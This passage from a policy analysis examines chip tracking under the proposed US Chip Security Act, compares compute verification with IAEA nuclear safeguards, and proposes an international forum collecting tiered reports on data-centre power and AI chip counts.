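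The industry has made conflicting statements about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

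The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them, but congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

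The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including on-site audits and response timing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, quotes the main provisions. The department would have a year to require some form of tracking, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it wanted them, up to two more to require them, so better protection against tampering could arrive as late as four years after the law.

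Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived. The bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

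Even a compulsory record would leave out most of the world's AI compute. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, which itself has around three-quarters of the total, and it cannot cover chips that China makes for itself. The United States would learn a great deal about computing capacity in Malaysia and the Emirates, without other governments getting any new information about American capacity.

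Tracking strong enough for a treaty is further off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take two to five years.

### Nuclear safeguards: where the comparison holds

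Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each facility's declaration against a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors measure the closing stock themselves and ask about any difference that measurement error cannot explain. They use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

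A chip balance would work the same way. Suppose a country starts the year with 1 million registered chips, receives 600,000 according to the makers' records, exports 50,000 and destroys 30,000 under supervision. It should have 1.52 million left. If inspectors count 1.49 million, 30,000 are missing, nearly enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector should be able to count them exactly, whereas a plant that processes plutonium in liquid form can measure it only approximately. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures to within 1 per cent, its uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

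Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, because most AI chips come from Taiwan and China would not accept Taiwan as an ordinary party to a treaty.

### Where the comparison fails

Tracking chips requires a reliable initial inventory, but chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 without any register of where they went. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same gap, but they could learn about past activity from the material itself. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Chips carry no comparable physical record of past use, so an inspector who found an undeclared cluster could not tell from the hardware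 what its owner had trained on it.

Lawful and banned uses of chips also look alike from outside. Uranium enriched for a power station differs measurably from uranium enriched for a bomb, and turning one into the other takes time and equipment. Operators can switch a data centre from running AI models to training them in a few hours, using the same chips. IAEA inspectors can leave a sealed store of nuclear material alone for months, whereas verifying a treaty on training would require almost continuous information from inside working data centres, many of which hold customers' confidential data.

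The treaties also differ in which countries would be inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI treaty would have to start by inspecting the two countries that have the most chips. American and Soviet arms control is a closer match, since the 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. But those inspectors counted missiles at military bases, while most AI chips belong to private companies that worry about competitors.

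### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to move leaders once they take it seriously, and that a staged start lets governments act before then. This argument depends on leaders coming to share Scher and colleagues' estimate of the risk. Congress is moving in the opposite direction. The same defence package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, to China for at least 18 months. Access to chips is the draft treaty's main reward for joining, and the United States is close to withdrawing it.

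Military sites are harder to verify because armed forces and intelligence agencies may own far more than 16 H100s and would not want foreign inspectors near them. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and acknowledges that other members might find this unfair. The bigger weakness is that a government planning to break the treaty could put its secret project in a military building, where the checks would be lightest. Inspectors could offset this only by tracking every chip on its way into such a building, so verification would again depend on production and sales records.

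Small clusters pose the opposite problem because there are so many of them. An owner could split 320 H100s into 20 groups of 16, none of which would need registering. For a larger run, 64 sites with 5,000 H100s each would match the 320,000 chips needed for 10^27 FLOP, and each site would draw only about 7 MW. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters to avoid registration and bans research into distributed training that would make this easier. It also rejects the argument that new chips will soon make old, untracked ones irrelevant, because the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, which does not fall as the total grows. This is right for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 320 chips can break, but matters much less for a cap of 10^27.

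More efficient algorithms could weaken any fixed cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and a developer would need 320 H100s instead of 320,000. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving.

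The proposal would ban the research that produces these gains, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and new ways of making them. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection could reveal most violations. It accepts that governments could abuse such powers, but argues that a few people controlling superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, and a chip register cannot replace it, because an algorithm can be developed and shared without changing the chip count. Without the ban, a treaty would have to keep lowering its cap and registering smaller and smaller clusters.

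## Who would join a compute forum, where it could sit and what it could ask for

A forum that only counted AI compute would ask much less of governments than a treaty limiting it, since nobody would have to admit inspectors or stop building. The forum would still depend heavily on the United States and China, because a forum of all the other countries would cover less than a fifth of the AI compute sold since 2022, by Epoch AI's count.

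### Four possible hosts

None of the obvious hosts has both countries inside, a staff that collects data and a right to demand it.

| Host | United States | China | Power to demand compute data | AI infrastructure work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member | Outside, could come by invitation | None over companies | Holds the factory data that G20 trade ministers want for a platform on older chips |
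| G20 | Member, and host in 2026 | Member | None, and no permanent staff | Some trade ministers agreed on that chip platform, without China |
| IEA | Member, but threatening to leave | Outside, co-operates as a partner | None, since its treaty covers oil | Projected data centres' electricity use and listed 93 large "AI factories" |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN member | UN member | None | The panel's first report and the first Dialogue session, both in July |

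The OECD already has most of what a compute forum would need. Its staff handle the steel data, the chip-factory database and the survey of cloud companies' AI chips, and one of its expert groups is working on how to measure compute. The difficulty is that China would have to accept an invitation from an organisation that now estimates Chinese steel subsidies without Chinese data.

Both countries belong to the G20, which has founded such bodies before, including the steel forum and the grain system. But it has no staff to run one, and its priorities change with each year's host. Leaders could raise the subject at their Miami summit in mid-December 2026, or wait until 2027, when Britain is due to host. The September trade meeting was not encouraging, because China did not join the declaration on excess capacity.

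The IEA would suit a forum that tracked only electricity. Its analysts know the subject, and Washington's complaint is about climate policy and energy scenarios, which leaves room for work on whether grids can supply data centres. But the United States has threatened to withdraw, which makes the agency a poor place to build a new data system.

The UN has the widest membership but the weakest tools. Its scientific panel assesses published evidence but cannot set or enforce rules, according to The Next Web. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, brings together governments, companies and researchers for two days a year. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format" and notes that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue's second session is due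 in May 2027.

Camelli and de Mooij of New York University want the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with six annexes. The annex on infrastructure deals with sharing access to compute, and none of the six would create a register of chips or data centres. Another would set minimum standards for disclosure, and governments could add a compute return there if the roadmap went ahead.

Universal membership also brings in many countries with little or no AI computing capacity to count. Camelli and de Mooij cite a figure of more than 150 countries with no AI computing hub. These governments would understandably care more about access to compute than about measuring it. A forum that spent its meetings on access might lose the United States, which is already leaving the UN department that handles statistics.

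The most workable arrangement would probably be for G20 leaders to endorse one reporting form and for each country to send it to an organisation it already belongs to, as countries do with their monthly oil figures. The United States might report through the OECD and China through a UN agency. A small central team would have to keep the definitions identical. This need not cost much, since the grain system ran on about $1.5 million a year.

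### Asking companies directly

The UN has also appealed to AI companies directly rather than through governments. On 23 June 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week. St. John (2026), in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, reports that he asked AI companies to disclose their carbon emissions and their use of water and land. He also wanted them to run entirely on renewable power by 2030. Renewables now supply 27 per cent of data centres' electricity, and coal about 30 per cent.

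The UN initiative also covers energy demand, but companies take part voluntarily, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). Only about a third of the estimated sites reported under the EU's compulsory scheme. A voluntary scheme will probably get a lower response, mostly from companies with good results to show. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will decide how hard to push the initiative.

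A compute forum could use the electricity figures if companies broke them down by country. Ireland could not work out the load Microsoft puts on its grid from the company's worldwide total. Even a national breakdown would not include data on the chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round by November and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's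 preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides' agenda to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer co-ordination against safety risks.

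On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Neither government's public account mentions sharing figures on chips or data centres.

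Chinese officials already have reason to fear that chip counts would help Washington tighten its export controls, and a dialogue that began in the trade talks will not reassure them.

There may still be an opening, because Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a wrong estimate of the other side's capacity could cause one. In an interview about trade in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggested that the two governments might build trust by starting with something relatively easy. For compute, that could be a common definition of a data centre's power, which neither would have to keep secret.

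### Who gains from common figures

Steel producers shared a glut, and each would have gained if the others had closed mills. AI companies are short of chips and electricity, and each wants more capacity than its rivals. They have little interest in a body that might one day tell them to slow down. The shared interests are instead in electricity supply and debt.

A developer that wants one 500 MW site might ask three neighbouring countries for a grid connection. If each energy ministry added 500 MW to its forecast, the region would plan for 1,500 MW. If the ministries compared project lists, they would find the duplicates before they paid for the power lines. Their electricity customers would gain, but the developer would be less able to use one government's tax breaks to bargain for larger ones from another.

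Lenders have a similar problem with forecasts of demand. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

Common figures could show one source of that risk. If customers will need 100 units of compute in 2028, and five companies each build 30 because each expects to win 30 per cent of the market, the total will be 150 units. A third of the capacity will stand idle or sell cheaply, and lenders will bear some of the loss. A published total of capacity under construction would reveal the 150 units early enough for banks to ask questions. It would not show which loan depends on which site, but supervisors could get that information more directly from the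 borrowers and lenders.

A firm that saw 150 units coming could build faster to sign up customers first. Rivals that knew one another's plans could also hold back supply together to keep prices high, so the forum should publish only totals that combine several companies. Companies that buy compute would welcome early signs of a surplus, but chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from scarcity would not.

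The United States would learn less from a forum than any other government and reveal more, because its companies own most of the world's AI compute and its intelligence agencies can estimate the rest. It might want a breakdown of China's chips, which China is unlikely to supply. China could gain standing by taking part and give up little, since its return would be based on the national total it already publishes.

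Countries that host other people's chips have more at stake. If a report from Malaysia or the UAE matched the sellers' records, it would help the government show that its data centres were not passing chips on to China, and might make export licences easier to get. A mismatch would make that harder to show and might make licences harder to get. European governments, Japan and Korea would get better planning data at little risk. The OECD's survey found public cloud regions in 39 economies, so perhaps 40 governments would have much to report. Those with small shares of world compute would probably join first.

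### A return in three tiers

Members differ so much in what they would disclose that a single set of questions would either ask too little or go unanswered. The proposed form therefore has three parts, and a government could join by completing only the first.

| Part | Contents | Supplier | Frequency | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power totals | IT power and site power of large data centres, by stage of construction | Energy ministry or regulator, from utilities | Every quarter | Everyone |
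| Chip counts | Number of AI chips in each speed class, and their combined speed | Statistical office, from owners and cloud companies | Every six months | Everyone, in pooled totals |
| Site files | Location, owner, main tenants, power and chips of each very large site | Operators, through their government | Yearly, and within 30 days of a large change | Governments that file their own |

The intervals are short because the stock grows so fast. If AI compute triples in a year, as it did in 2025, a December figure published the following May is 37 per cent below the actual stock, and a quarterly figure published after 45 days is 13 per cent below it.

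The power totals should cover sites that draw at least 50 MW, the size at which American regulators want utilities to register large customers. Governments would classify each site as announced, under construction, ready but empty, or operating, based on its state on the last day of the quarter. A project should count as under construction only once it has a signed grid connection agreement and equipment on order, which would keep speculative requests in the announced category.

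These totals are the figures outsiders could check best, using satellite estimates, building permits and utilities' meter readings. In a country with only one large site, the total would reveal that site's size, but an analyst could usually estimate the size from the cooling equipment anyway.

The form should sort chips by peak 16-bit speed, not by maker, because a class for Google's chips would publicly reveal the size of Google's fleet. Boundaries at 500 and 2,000 trillion FLOP/s would put China's LX2 processor in the lowest class, the H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 in the middle and Nvidia's GB200 in the highest. Owners would also report each class's combined speed at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision. If fewer than three companies contributed, the secretariat would merge their figures into a regional total.

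To check a chip count, the secretariat could compare it with deliveries recorded by chip sellers, if their governments collected those records, and with the country's own power total. Suppose a government reports 800 MW of operating IT power, 200,000 middle-class chips and 150,000 top-class ones. If they are H100s at 1.45 kW and GB200s at 2.09 kW, they need

200,000 × 1.45 kW + 150,000 × 2.09 kW ≈ 604 MW.

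That leaves 196 MW unaccounted for. Ordinary servers may use it, but it could also power another 94,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 238,000 H100s. So the country's AI compute would be between 580,000 and 817,000 H100-equivalents. From the 800 MW figure alone, it could be anything up to about 970,000. The chip counts would narrow the range a great deal, but only if the government reported them honestly.

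At first, only a few governments could exchange files on their sites. The files would cover sites above 100 MW and include the speed of the network linking the chips. For a foreign-owned site, both the host government and the owner's government would file, as IEA members do for oil stored abroad. Governments could say how many sites they were withholding, including military ones, without giving their locations.

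Members would need new legislation or a separate agreement to exchange such files, because the EU's confidentiality clause and the American law that restricts statistical returns to statistical uses would prevent it. The United States and China would be unlikely to exchange them outside an arms-control treaty. The first exchanges would more plausibly involve the United States and the countries that import its chips.

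Many members would probably leave the chip counts blank, as members of the steel forum did with subsidised loans, unless omissions were conspicuous. The secretariat should therefore publish a table that names each government, marks every figure it left out and gives an outside estimate for it. China could then report its power total and the total 16-bit computing capacity it already announces, leave the counts by chip class blank and still be a useful member.

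### The case against a forum

Critics could argue that a forum would duplicate existing work. Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual sites and for the world, and it does not need 40 governments to agree on the text. A forum would probably be slower, and its reports blander. It could even do harm if a government used the low figure it had submitted to discredit a better private estimate.

The reply to critics is that the forum would cost little and could add data that private trackers lack, especially on tenants, small sites and countries without public permits. The forum would have to show this in practice, and members could set a test for its first two years. The data they report should change outsiders' estimates for at least several countries by more than those estimates' margins of error. If it does not, the critics are right and the forum should close.

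A second objection is that official figures would intensify the competition to build computing capacity. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, and Chinese ministries already set targets for national computing speed. A quarterly ranking would show both countries who was ahead and give ambitious ministers elsewhere a reason to subsidise unneeded data centres.

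Bad estimates can feed a race too. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Washington still went on to build a very large missile force, so correcting an estimate does not necessarily slow anyone down. Accurate figures might also push China to build faster by confirming how far behind it is. The forum could weaken the scoreboard effect, though not remove it, by publishing utilisation beside capacity, which would expose idle computing centres as waste.

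A demand for chip counts might also stall the talks meant to set up a US–China incident channel, which could matter in an emergency. Statisticians should therefore run the forum separately from those talks, and American negotiators should keep it off the agenda until both countries are filing some data.

The most serious worry is that a list of the largest AI sites would help an enemy choose what to bomb, sabotage or hack. Much of this information is already public in Epoch AI's database, building permits and company announcements, but exact chip counts, tenants, network links and military sites are mostly not public. A secretariat that held all of this on one server would attract hackers.

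Most of this risk comes from the site files, because the power totals and chip counts do not give locations. Members could reduce it by never building a central database. Each government would keep its own files and open one only when another government that owned or hosted the same site asked to compare figures.
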